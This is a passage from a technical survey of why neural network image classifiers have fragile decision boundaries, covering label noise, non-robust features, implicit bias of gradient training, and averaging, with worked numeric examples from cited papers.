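2. Once those scores have the right sign, training can lower the loss by making them larger, whether or not the boundary moves.
3. Networks that fit the training labels equally well can have close or distant boundaries, and the loss does not distinguish between them.
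4. A designer who wants a stable boundary must therefore change the loss or the network.

The second premise follows from rescaling, because doubling scores that already have the right sign lowers the loss without moving the boundary. This doesn't prove the boundary will end up close to the data. A supporter of View 1 can accept all three premises and reply that gradient descent tends to produce stable boundaries even though the loss doesn't favor them. To answer this, supporters of View 2 need evidence that gradient descent has no such tendency, or that it tends to produce unstable boundaries.

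Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that gradient descent can favor unstable networks even when much more stable ones exist. In their setting, two-layer networks trained on many well-separated clusters classify new inputs accurately but are easy to fool, and making the networks wider does not help. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves a similar result for perturbed training inputs, but leaves open whether it extends to deeper networks or other training methods. *Feature Averaging* (2024) also attributes instability to a bias of gradient descent.

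In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) construct families of classification problems for which any accurate network of a fixed architecture is unstable, even though accurate and stable networks of other sizes exist. They accept View 2's diagnosis but reject its usual remedies. They argue that adversarial training within a fixed architecture can increase stability only by reducing accuracy, that adding a regulariser to the loss does not help either, and that the size of the network has to change with the data.

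Their theorem has a condition that limits its reach. To guarantee q unstable examples, the training and validation sets together must contain at least

C × (q × (N₁ + 1) × … × (N_m + 1))^{3/2}

examples, where N₁ to N_m are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers and C is an unspecified constant. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, guaranteeing one unstable example takes about a million examples times C. A third such layer raises this to about a billion times C, so for deep networks the requirement soon exceeds any real data set. The guaranteed share of unstable examples also shrinks as the data set grows, because q can grow only as fast as the two-thirds power of the number of examples. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a high class stability, which is an average over inputs.

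Brau and colleagues represent the constructive side of View 2. They recommend networks with a known Lipschitz constant, trained to produce large score margins, mainly because such networks provide a guarantee with a single run. They also note that a network trained on heavily altered inputs may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. They are therefore arguing that constraints make it possible to certify stability with little computation, which is a weaker claim than saying unconstrained networks can't be stable.

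### View 3: the data set the limit

1. If a classifier fits two training inputs with different labels, neither input margin can exceed the distance between them.
2. Real data contain wrong labels. They also contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.
3. A classifier trained only for accuracy will fit those labels and use those patterns.
4. Smoothness constraints therefore treat a symptom, and the cause remains in the data.

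Suppose two inputs are 0.5 apart and have opposite labels, and a designer limits the Lipschitz constant to 1. The two scores can then differ by at most 0.5. If the classifier fits both labels, at least one score has a magnitude of at most 0.25, which gives a confidence of at most 0.56. The constraint can lower the confidence or make the classifier get one label wrong, but if the classifier fits both labels, the boundary is still within 0.5 of each input.

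The argument about patterns comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They define a feature as any function that computes a number from an input, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of −1 and 1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average over the data distribution. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input.

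Suppose one input number is 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the classes are equally common. Multiplying this number by 100 gives a feature that always equals the label, so the average product is 1. An attacker who can shift the number by 0.015 reduces the product to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which means the feature now points to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks rely on many non-robust features in ordinary photographs, meaning features that match the labels well but are unstable. When they filtered training images to keep mainly robust features, ordinary training on those images produced a much more stable network. But they filtered the images using an adversarially trained network, so the process already included explicit training for stability. They also allow for other causes of instability, and state that networks will remain vulnerable unless someone explicitly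 discourages them from using non-robust features, which is close to the conclusion of View 2. Bastounis and colleagues likewise trace the instability in their proof to a non-robust feature.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove the main theorem on wrong labels in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. It states that, with enough training examples, fitting randomly mislabelled data makes a substantial share of inputs vulnerable to small perturbations, whatever the training method. However, they calculate that the required number of examples is impossibly large for standard image sets. They also prove that on some distributions a classifier can fit the wrong labels and still be stable at almost all inputs. They argue that the harm researchers observe in practice must therefore depend partly on the biases of the network and its training.

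Two other papers question how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which use no such features and seem to be blind spots of one particular set of weights. Cleaning the data might not remove these bugs.

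### View 4: averaging removes the instability

1. Two training runs of the same recipe draw different boundaries, and one network may give different answers for nearby inputs.
2. Much of this variation is irregular, so different runs, or different nearby inputs, produce different errors.
3. Averaging cancels errors that differ and preserves what the predictions have in common.
4. Averaged predictions can therefore be stable without a constraint on any single network.

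This view combines two lines of research on different kinds of stability. The first averages predictions over training runs to make them stable across retraining. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that averaging the predictions of independently trained networks reduces the variability between runs. A version that needs only one training run, combined with another technique, reduced variability by up to 61% without extra training compute. The second line of research averages predictions over noisy copies of an input to make them stable under input perturbation, as in Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier.

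Some of the variation between runs may be due to chance in the test set, because a run can score well on one finite set of examples without being better in general. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this effect from genuine variation between runs for BERT, a language network. BERT-Base showed little genuine variation, while the larger BERT-Large showed a significant amount. Neither result shows how often runs disagree on individual inputs.

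The second premise is the weak point. If one perturbation makes every network in a group assign more than half of its probability to the same wrong class, the group's average does so too. Ilyas and colleagues expect this to happen because independently trained networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features, which they also offer as the reason an attack on one network often fools another. Averaging over runs is more likely to help against vulnerabilities specific to one set of weights.

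Smoothing over noise avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any base classifier. But it works by limiting the slope of the averaged score, and getting useful radii also required training the base network on noisy images. One can therefore read it as imposing smoothness on the vote, which makes it a doubtful example of a method that does without imposed smoothness.

### Five factual questions

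The views part on five questions that proofs or experiments can address:

1. *What do arbitrary labels force?* A network that fits random or wrong labels may need a boundary close to most inputs, or only close to the mislabelled ones.
2. *Where does gradient training lead?* Among networks that fit the same labels, training may favour high class stability, low class stability or neither.
3. *What does size buy?* Extra parameters may make ordinary training produce stable boundaries, or may only make such boundaries possible.
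4. *How far do retrained networks agree?* This covers both churn on unaltered inputs and whether the same perturbation fools several runs.
5. *What do constraints alter?* They may move the boundary away from the data at little cost in accuracy, or may gain distance only by giving up accurate predictions.

The table lists the answer that each view needs.

| Question | View 1: training is enough | View 2: build in or train for stability | View 3: data set the limit | View 4: average |
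|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels | The damage stays close to the wrong labels | Training reaches high confidence on them without securing a stable boundary | Fitting them brings the boundary close to many inputs, whatever the training method | The damage differs between runs or nearby inputs |
| Gradient training | It favours distant boundaries | It favours close boundaries, or has no preference | It uses whatever predicts the labels, stable or not | It reaches a different boundary in each run |
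| Size | Larger networks become stable under ordinary training | Size allows stability but does not produce it | Size helps little while the data stay the same | Larger networks still vary in ways that averaging can remove |
| Retrained networks | They agree on most inputs | They may agree and still share a weakness | The same perturbations fool them | They make different errors, which cancel |
| Constraints | They add little to ordinary training | They move the boundary away at an acceptable cost | They gain distance by giving up labels or useful patterns | They add little to averaging |

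Some answers would fit more than one view. If the same perturbation fools every run, that counts against averaging over runs, but the cause could be the training method or the data. To tell View 2 from View 3, researchers have to change one of these while keeping the other fixed.

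## What arbitrary and wrong labels do to the boundary

Randomising the labels is one way to test how much they shape the boundary. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random label from the ten classes. They then trained four networks without explicit regularisers, using the same settings as for the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
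|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

The networks fitted almost every random label, although their test accuracy was no better than guessing. A larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random ImageNet labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of pure noise.

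Explicit regularisers did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of them, but the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay on. Regularisers also affected accuracy on the true labels more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Removing all of them lowered ImageNet test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, and restoring only the random alterations of the training images raised it to 72.95%.

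*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these results that the learning algorithm generalises well even though its model class isn't simple. If ordinary training produces simple boundaries on real data, as View 1 holds, it can't be because the networks are unable to produce complicated ones.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights. The construction reduces each input to one number, its position along a fixed direction, and sorts the inputs by position. It then places a bend in the score just before each input. An input's score depends only on the bends before it, so the construction can set the weights one at a time, from the first input to the last.

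This fit has a very unstable boundary. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the images' positions on the line span at most √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so neighbouring images are at most 0.0011 apart on average. Under random two-class labels, about three quarters of the images have a neighbour with the opposite label. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, moving one of these images by about 0.001 along the line would typically change its predicted class.

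### Why the network is confident when there is nothing to learn

The training loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label, whether or not that label is right. If the loss averages 0.01 over the training inputs, the average of p is at least e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.990. Zhang and colleagues report that the loss of their AlexNet and fully connected networks converged to zero on random labels, so mean confidence over the training inputs must have been close to 1.

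There are reasons to expect confidence on new inputs too, although it does not follow from this. Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Double Descent*, point out that a network that memorises its training data can lower its training loss by raising its overall confidence, and so could make nearly certain predictions on unseen examples. They fitted models of increasing size to 250 simulated examples whose true class probabilities they knew. The large models' predictions were closer to an exaggerated version of those probabilities than to the probabilities themselves. One such exaggeration turns 0.6 into 0.88.

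Networks learn real and random labels differently. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real labels, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run, but examples differed much less in difficulty when the data were random. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on unseen images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, which suggests that it learned shared patterns before exceptions.

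Arpit and colleagues also found that regularisers, especially dropout, could hinder networks from fitting random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. A network can still learn about the images themselves when their labels are entirely random. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training first on random labels can help a network when it is then trained on other images, but can also hurt if its later layers become too specialised.

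### How close the boundary has to come

Fitting two inputs with different labels limits their margins only if the inputs are close together, and random points in many dimensions are far apart. If each of an image's 3,072 numbers is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected squared distance between two such images is 3,072/6 = 512. They therefore typically lie about 22.6 apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. Among 50,000 such images, even the closest pair is about 21 apart.

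Suppose we assign these images arbitrary labels from two classes and classify every input by the label of its nearest training image. If an input is within half the distance from a training image to the nearest one with the opposite label, it is closer to the first image than to any image with the opposite label, so it gets the first image's label. Every training image therefore has an input margin above 10, even though its label is arbitrary.

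New images drawn in the same way have much smaller margins because each is almost equally far from all the training images. Its distances to the nearest training image of each label typically differ by less than 0.1, and a step of roughly 0.1 can change which of the two is nearer. Class stability is then about a hundredth of the average margin of the training images. A fit to arbitrary labels can be very stable at the inputs it has memorised and unstable almost everywhere else.

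Zhang and colleagues suggest that photographs are closer together than random-pixel images, and that this may be why their network began to fit random-pixel images sooner than photographs with random labels.

Arpit and colleagues measured the share of CIFAR-10 validation images whose predicted class they could change by moving each pixel by at most 0.3 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That is a Euclidean distance of at most about 0.065 in the units used for CIFAR-10 so far. The share was much higher after training on random labels than on real ones, and it rose with the proportion of random labels. As with any attack-based measure, these shares are lower limits.

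On the training images, the share rose and then fell. Arpit and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss, which keeps pushing training inputs away from the boundary even after the network classifies them correctly. So the unstable inputs are not necessarily the ones the network memorised.

### How many parameters a safe radius needs

In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any labels and keep each label fixed within a chosen safe radius of its input. They define ρ as the safe radius divided by half the smallest distance between two differently labelled inputs. At ρ = 1, the safe regions around the closest such inputs touch, and no continuous network can keep both labels fixed throughout them.

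They prove that the following numbers of parameters are enough for N training inputs of d numbers each. The formulas omit constants, logarithmic factors and a term for the connections to the input. The last column gives the upper end of each range for a data set the size of CIFAR-10.

| Ratio ρ | Sufficient parameters | Upper end of range for N = 50,000, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | 0.00000007 |
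| From there to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | 0.0036 |
| From there to 1 | N d² ρ⁴ | 1 |

In the middle range, the network may give the wrong label on an arbitrarily small share of each safe region. Fitting the labels with no safe radius already takes about √N parameters, so a tiny safe radius needs no extra parameters. In the last range, however, doubling the radius multiplies the number of parameters that is enough by 16.

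Kim and colleagues also prove that some data sets require a first layer of at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) neurons. For data sets of CIFAR-10's size, this minimum is 768 neurons (about 2.4 million first-layer weights) at ρ = 0.5 and 2,489 neurons (about 7.6 million weights) at ρ = 0.9.

The proof uses d inputs of one class, each one unit from the origin along a different axis, and a single input of the other class at the origin. A first layer with m neurons computes m weighted sums of the input. If m is smaller than d, some changes to the input leave all of these sums the same. Whatever the weights, at least one axis input lies within √(m/d) of a point that has the same sums as the origin. If the safe regions are too large for that distance, two inputs that need different labels produce the same output. Avoiding this requires ρ ≤ √(m/d), or m ≥ ρ²d.

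The two results leave a wide gap. At ρ = 0.5, N d² ρ⁴ is about 30 billion, over ten thousand times the 2.4 million weights that some data sets require. The lower bound concerns the hardest arrangement of inputs, and real photographs may need fewer weights. Both results are about which networks exist, and neither shows which ones training finds. They also cover stability only near the training inputs, whereas the theorem on size by von Berg and colleagues concerns stability averaged over the data distribution. That theorem assumes label noise or a model that cannot represent the true classes exactly.

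### How a few wrong labels expose many inputs

Most labels in real data sets are correct, but some are wrong. The harm a wrong label does depends on how many inputs lie near the mislabeled example.

Suppose the inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters, each 0.2 across and far from the others, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class. A random 2% of the training labels are wrong, and the classifier fits them all. If a cluster contains a mislabelled training example, every input in that cluster is within 0.2 of that example, so an attacker who can move an input by 0.2 can make the classifier misclassify it. The table gives the expected share of inputs that are vulnerable in this way, for 100 clusters and for 100,000.

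| Training examples | Wrong labels | Inputs within reach of one, 100 clusters | Inputs within reach of one, 100,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 25,000 | 500 | 99% | 0.5% |

The share of wrong labels is 2% in every row. With 100 clusters, adding data makes the problem worse because each new wrong label is likely to land in a cluster that had none. The classifier only has to be wrong at the mislabelled points, so it can still be right on almost every unaltered input, and test accuracy would not reveal the problem.

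*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this argument. The proof assumes that a limited number of balls cover a large share of the data, that no ball is too rare, and that each ball contains a single true class. With enough training examples, any classifier that fits the noisy labels is then vulnerable throughout those balls, whatever its architecture. For the 100 clusters, the paper's formula guarantees a 95% probability that every input is vulnerable once there are about 38,000 training examples.

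They tested the idea on a two-class problem made from one image of a 0 and one of a 1, with random noise added to each copy. When the image noise was weak, the copies were so similar that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it stayed robust to attack. With stronger image noise, it fitted all the wrong labels. At one level of image noise, test error stayed near zero over a range of label noise while error under attack rose sharply. On the full MNIST set, label noise also raised error under attack much faster than test error.

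Sanyal and colleagues also found that, in the two-class network's last layer before the output, most images altered by successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. These findings are better evidence that wrong labels cause the vulnerability than a correlation alone would be.

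Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were among the randomised ones. It therefore still fitted most of the random labels. On real data, adversarial training also tended to leave unusual but correctly labelled images unfitted, without distinguishing them from mislabelled ones.

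### Whether wrong labels explain fragile image classifiers

The theorem by Paleka and Sanyal drops the assumptions that each ball has one true class and a minimum share of the data. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover a region that contains a share μ of the data, let η be the rate of wrong labels, and let δ be the accepted probability of failure. If there are at least

(8N / (μη)) × ln(2N/δ)

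training examples, every classifier that fits them is vulnerable within a distance of ρ on at least a quarter of μ. The weaker assumptions have a price. For the 100 clusters, the formula asks for about 330,000 examples and guarantees only 25%.

The number of balls can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need more than 10^784 examples at a radius of 0.2 per pixel, yet experiments with 50,000 already show the effect. They considered whether images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which would reduce the number of balls. In an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, the error under attack reached 80% at a radius of 0.001 with 70% label noise, and at 0.004 with 10% noise, so a fourfold increase in radius offset a sevenfold drop in noise. If covering alone explained this, the images would have to vary in only about 1.4 directions.

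A better proof would not remove the difficulty. Paleka and Sanyal prove that for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a stable fit exists even for 1.01^d noisy examples, where d is the number of dimensions. At d = 3,072, this is about 19 trillion examples. The fit confines each wrong label to a tiny region with hardly any other inputs nearby.

Paleka and Sanyal offer a small example of why a trained network might do worse. The data lie along a line in a plane. One classifier gives each wrong label a very short interval on the line. Another gives it a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line at the wrong label and whose wide bar runs just above the line. Every input under the bar is a short step from the wrong class, although the classifier still labels it correctly. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks behave somewhat like the second classifier because they change smoothly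 in directions in which the data do not vary. They present this as an illustration rather than an exact account, but it shows that such smoothness can let one wrong label leave many correctly classified inputs close to the wrong class.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. They trained other networks on labels with random errors at the same rates, and others on the original labels. Human errors did less harm than random ones on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as stable as the one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled tended to be unusual, so fewer ordinary images would lie near them.

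The original labels contain a few mistakes, which Sanyal and colleagues found by inspection, but adding many more human labeling mistakes to CIFAR-10 barely changed the result. This limits how much of the instability wrong labels can explain. Sanyal and colleagues also conclude that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network stable.

### Fragile boundaries from correct labels

Ilyas and colleagues argue that correct labels can also produce a fragile boundary if the patterns that predict them are easy to reverse. In their second experiment, they slightly altered a photograph of one class, say a dog, so that an ordinary network classified it as another, say a cat. They then labelled the altered photograph "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set. Every label in the new set looks wrong to a person.

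A new network trained only on these images classified the unaltered test images with good accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues' networks, trained on random labels, reached about 10%. In one version of the new set, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so the visible content of the photographs carried almost no information about the labels. The network must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned also applied to real photographs. So at least some of the directions in which a tiny step changes the class also help predict it.

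Nakkiran replied in 2019 with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he constructed adversarial examples that exploit no predictive features, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. They accept the counterexample because they allow that adversarial examples can have other causes. The two findings are compatible, but neither shows what share of the instability comes from each cause.

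People may also not be blind to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images tested, their guesses were correct well above chance. More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. On that account, the fault would lie in how the network encodes the data.

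Labels can also be correct but too coarse. Sanyal and colleagues trained simple networks on separate blobs of points in a plane and found that the boundaries were too simple for a stable classifier and passed close to many blobs. A nearest-neighbour boundary wound between the blobs and stayed away from them. This counts against View 1's third premise, that a simple boundary lies far from the data.

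They reasoned that finer labels would force a network to separate groups that it could otherwise lump together. Using CIFAR-100, which sorts its fine classes into broader groups, they trained one network on the fine classes and added up its scores within each group, and trained another directly on the groups. The first was harder to fool at every perturbation size they tried, although both networks were trained on the same photographs, without adversarial training.

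## How training changes confidence and the boundary

Ordinary training keeps raising a classifier's confidence after the classifier has fitted every training label, whether or not the decision boundary is still moving. Many networks can fit the same labels, and where the boundary settles depends on which one gradient training produces. In some settings, it provably produces a fragile network, even though all the labels are correct and the classes are far apart.

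### Why confidence keeps rising

The training loss described earlier, −ln p, is called cross-entropy. With two classes, the label's probability p depends only on the score gap m, the label's score minus the other class's score, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

| Score gap | Probability of the label | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
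| 12 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |

The last column equals 1 − p, which shrinks quickly as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. Tripling every score widens a gap of 2 to 6, raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.998, and cuts the loss about fiftyfold without moving the boundary.

Misclassified examples limit the growth of the scores. If an example has a gap of −2, tripling the scores raises its loss from 2.13 to 6.00. If all the other examples have a gap of 2, tripling raises the average loss when more than about 3% of the examples are misclassified. Once the network has fitted every label, scaling up the scores always lowers the loss.

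The smallest possible case has two training inputs, 1 and −1, with opposite labels, and a score of wx with a single weight w. Training starts at w = 0 and follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Confidence on the training inputs reaches 0.88 after 8.4 units of training time, 0.998 after about 408 and 0.999994 after about 163,000. The boundary stays at zero throughout. Longer training can therefore raise confidence without improving the boundary.

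Many neural networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by one factor multiplies the score by a fixed power of that factor. For a two-layer ReLU network the power is two, so doubling the weights quadruples the scores. Lyu and Li (2020) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved a theorem about training homogeneous networks, which Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir restate in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. If gradient flow on cross-entropy fits every training label with a small enough loss, the loss then falls towards zero and the overall size of the weights grows without limit. The proportions between the weights settle down, and these alone determine the predicted classes, so the boundary approaches a fixed position while confidence on the training inputs approaches 1.

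The approach can be extremely slow. In their experiments, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir trained until the loss fell below 10^(−30), which for their loss means a score of at least 69 on every training example. The gradients became so small that the researchers had to raise the learning rate, which scales each weight adjustment, by 10% every 100 steps.

### Which margin training maximises

If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) converges to the direction with the maximum margin, according to a 2018 theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues that Li and colleagues cite. A linear classifier's input margin is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so this direction also maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. That distance is the smallest input margin in the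 training set, not the class stability.

For homogeneous networks, the theorem refers to the following problem. Let θ be the list of all the weights in the network.

Minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to every training input having a score of the correct sign and a size of at least 1.

The margin-maximisation problem is to find weights that make the smallest training score as large as possible relative to the weights' overall size, raised to the power at which scores grow as the weights are scaled up. Gradient flow converges in direction to a point that satisfies the problem's first-order optimality (KKT) conditions. This point may not be optimal, even locally.

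In a network, this margin can differ greatly from the distance to the boundary because the size of the weights doesn't determine how steeply the score changes near an input. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir show this with two networks. In a 100-dimensional version, each of the 100 training inputs has the value 10 in its own coordinate and 0 in all the others, and half of the inputs belong to each class. Both networks have one hidden neuron per training input, which adds to or subtracts from the score according to that input's label.

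| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of neuron j, when positive | 0.2xⱼ − 1 | 0.1xⱼ |
| Size of the score at every training input | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 204 | 101 |
| Input margin of every training input | At least 5 | About 1.4 |

Both networks assign a confidence of 0.73 to every training input. Network B has smaller weights, so it does better on the minimisation problem, but its neurons respond to any positive value. Adding 0.2 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to the opposite class switches on 50 neurons, which together cancel the score of 1. This step has a length of only 1.41. The same step switches on no neurons in network A, because each neuron there stays off until its coordinate exceeds 5.

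### Data on which training selects a fragile network

The pair shows that the minimisation problem can favour the fragile network. To show that training ends up with one, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that under certain assumptions about the data, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions is fragile, whatever its width. The inputs have d coordinates and length √d, each class makes up at least a fixed share of them, and they are almost perpendicular to one another. The number of examples, m, can be at most

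(d + 1) / (3(q + 1)),

where q is the largest inner product between two different inputs, ignoring its sign.

A single perturbation, added to inputs of one class and subtracted from inputs of the other, then changes the predicted class of every training input. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/m), and it points along the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The KKT conditions make each neuron's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs, so a step in this direction affects many neurons slightly and their effects add up. A wide enough network could fit the same labels while requiring a perturbation of length proportional to √d to change any of its predictions on the training inputs.

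For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, as in CIFAR-10, the limit on the number of examples is only 1,024 if all are exactly perpendicular, and about eight if they point in random directions. The experiments used far more, up to about 31,600 examples in up to 1,000 dimensions. In each experiment, at least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest score, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted class of all those examples.

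In those experiments, which used random labels, gradient training brought the boundary close to the training inputs. The labels didn't require this, because a classifier can fit arbitrary labels on widely spaced random inputs without a boundary close to them, as shown by the nearest-image argument in the previous section.

Frei and colleagues prove a similar result for new inputs rather than training inputs. Their data come from k Gaussian clusters, each belonging to one class. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and lie √d from the origin. Given somewhat more than k training examples, a network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies new inputs accurately. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) changes the prediction for nearly all new inputs.

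Frei and colleagues also construct a stable network with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron responds only to inputs near its cluster. Changing this network's prediction takes a perturbation longer than √d/8, so its advantage over the trained network grows with the square root of the number of clusters, k. A linear classifier illustrates the trained network's weakness. If the classifier's weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, it classifies almost every input correctly, but an attacker can use all k centres at once. The trained ReLU network isn't linear, but Frei and colleagues show that it is sensitive in the same way.

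Wrong labels or a lack of stable patterns cannot explain the fragility in this setting, because all the labels are correct and the clusters are far apart. This supports View 2's claim that training itself can produce an unstable boundary. The trained classifier relies on the signed sum of cluster centres even though more stable features are available. That sum still fits Ilyas and colleagues' description of a non-robust feature, since it predicts the label well and a small perturbation can reverse it.

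The proof requires extremely well-separated clusters. With 3,072 dimensions and exactly perpendicular centres, its conditions allow at most 307 clusters if each is a single point, and nine if each has a radius of about 1. If the standard deviation is 1 in every coordinate, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. The effect may well appear under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover ordinary photographs or deep networks.

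### Restoring stability with a different activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study nearly the same data but change the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. A ReLU neuron's output depends on how far the input extends in the direction of the neuron's weights. Min and Vidal multiply this output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. When their exponent p is 3, the multiplier is the cosine squared, so an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the ReLU output. Neurons therefore respond mainly to inputs that point in almost the same direction as their weights.

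One analysis compares two classifiers for K clusters whose centres are perpendicular and one unit from the origin. The first uses only the average direction of each class. The second has a separate term for each cluster centre and raises the input's overlap with that centre to the power p. Both classify unaltered inputs accurately when the clusters are tight enough. However, a perturbation of about 1/√K is enough to make the first fail, while the second, with p of at least 2, withstands perturbations up to about 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres.

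Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and the input is at a cluster centre. An attacker takes a step of 0.1 that changes the input's overlap with every centre by 0.01. In the classifier based on averages, the 100 small changes add up to 1, enough to cancel the entire score. In the classifier with separate centres and p = 2, the overlap with the correct centre falls from 1 to 0.99, and its square is 0.98. The 50 centres of the opposite class together subtract only 50 × 0.01² = 0.005, so the score is still 0.975.

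Min and Vidal prove these distances for classifiers they construct by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow leads to the two classifiers, and support this with partial analysis and experiments. The conjecture applies to very wide networks with small starting weights, and to exponents from 3 up to some limit, since very large exponents switch off nearly all the neurons and stall training. They also report that the new activation made two-layer networks much more robust on real data sets.

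If the conjecture holds, a designer can get a stable boundary in this setting with the ordinary loss and no limit on the slope. This would still mean changing the network's design, as View 2 recommends, but not adding a smoothness constraint. The example also shows that knowing gradient training favours small weights isn't enough to predict stability, because networks with weights of the same size can have very different boundaries if their activation functions differ.

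### Counting regions during training

Measurements on photographs give a less direct view of the boundary. Most of the region counts by Li and colleagues are averages along straight lines between random pairs of training images. The counts fell with larger learning rates (tested from 0.001 to 0.1) and with fewer images per weight adjustment (tested from 256 to 1,024). Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also reduced the number of regions.

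They chose this measure partly because, unlike the average score gap on the training images, it does not change when the scores grow. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the average score gap was only weakly related to the generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test error. The number of regions had a correlation of 0.98 with the generalisation gap for each of three network types.

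For one network, an 18-layer ResNet, they also followed the count during training, averaged over different training settings:

| Passes through the data | Average regions per line | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | – |
| 20 | 3.14 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 3.02 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 3.25 | 30.4 |
| 200 | 3.26 | 31.6 |

A network that fits all its labels must have at least two regions on any line between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, nine out of ten random pairs are of different classes, so the average must be at least about 1.9 regions. The trained network averages only about 1.4 more, so its boundary is fairly simple along lines between images. The number of regions barely changes after the twentieth pass, although the regions may still move or change size.

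This is some support for View 1, but the lines test directions towards other photographs, whereas an attacker searches for the worst direction. The correlation is also with accuracy on unaltered images. It was −0.53 after 20 passes, so the count is informative only late in training.

Li and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate with a theorem that bounds the average number of regions by a constant times

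N / (r²η),

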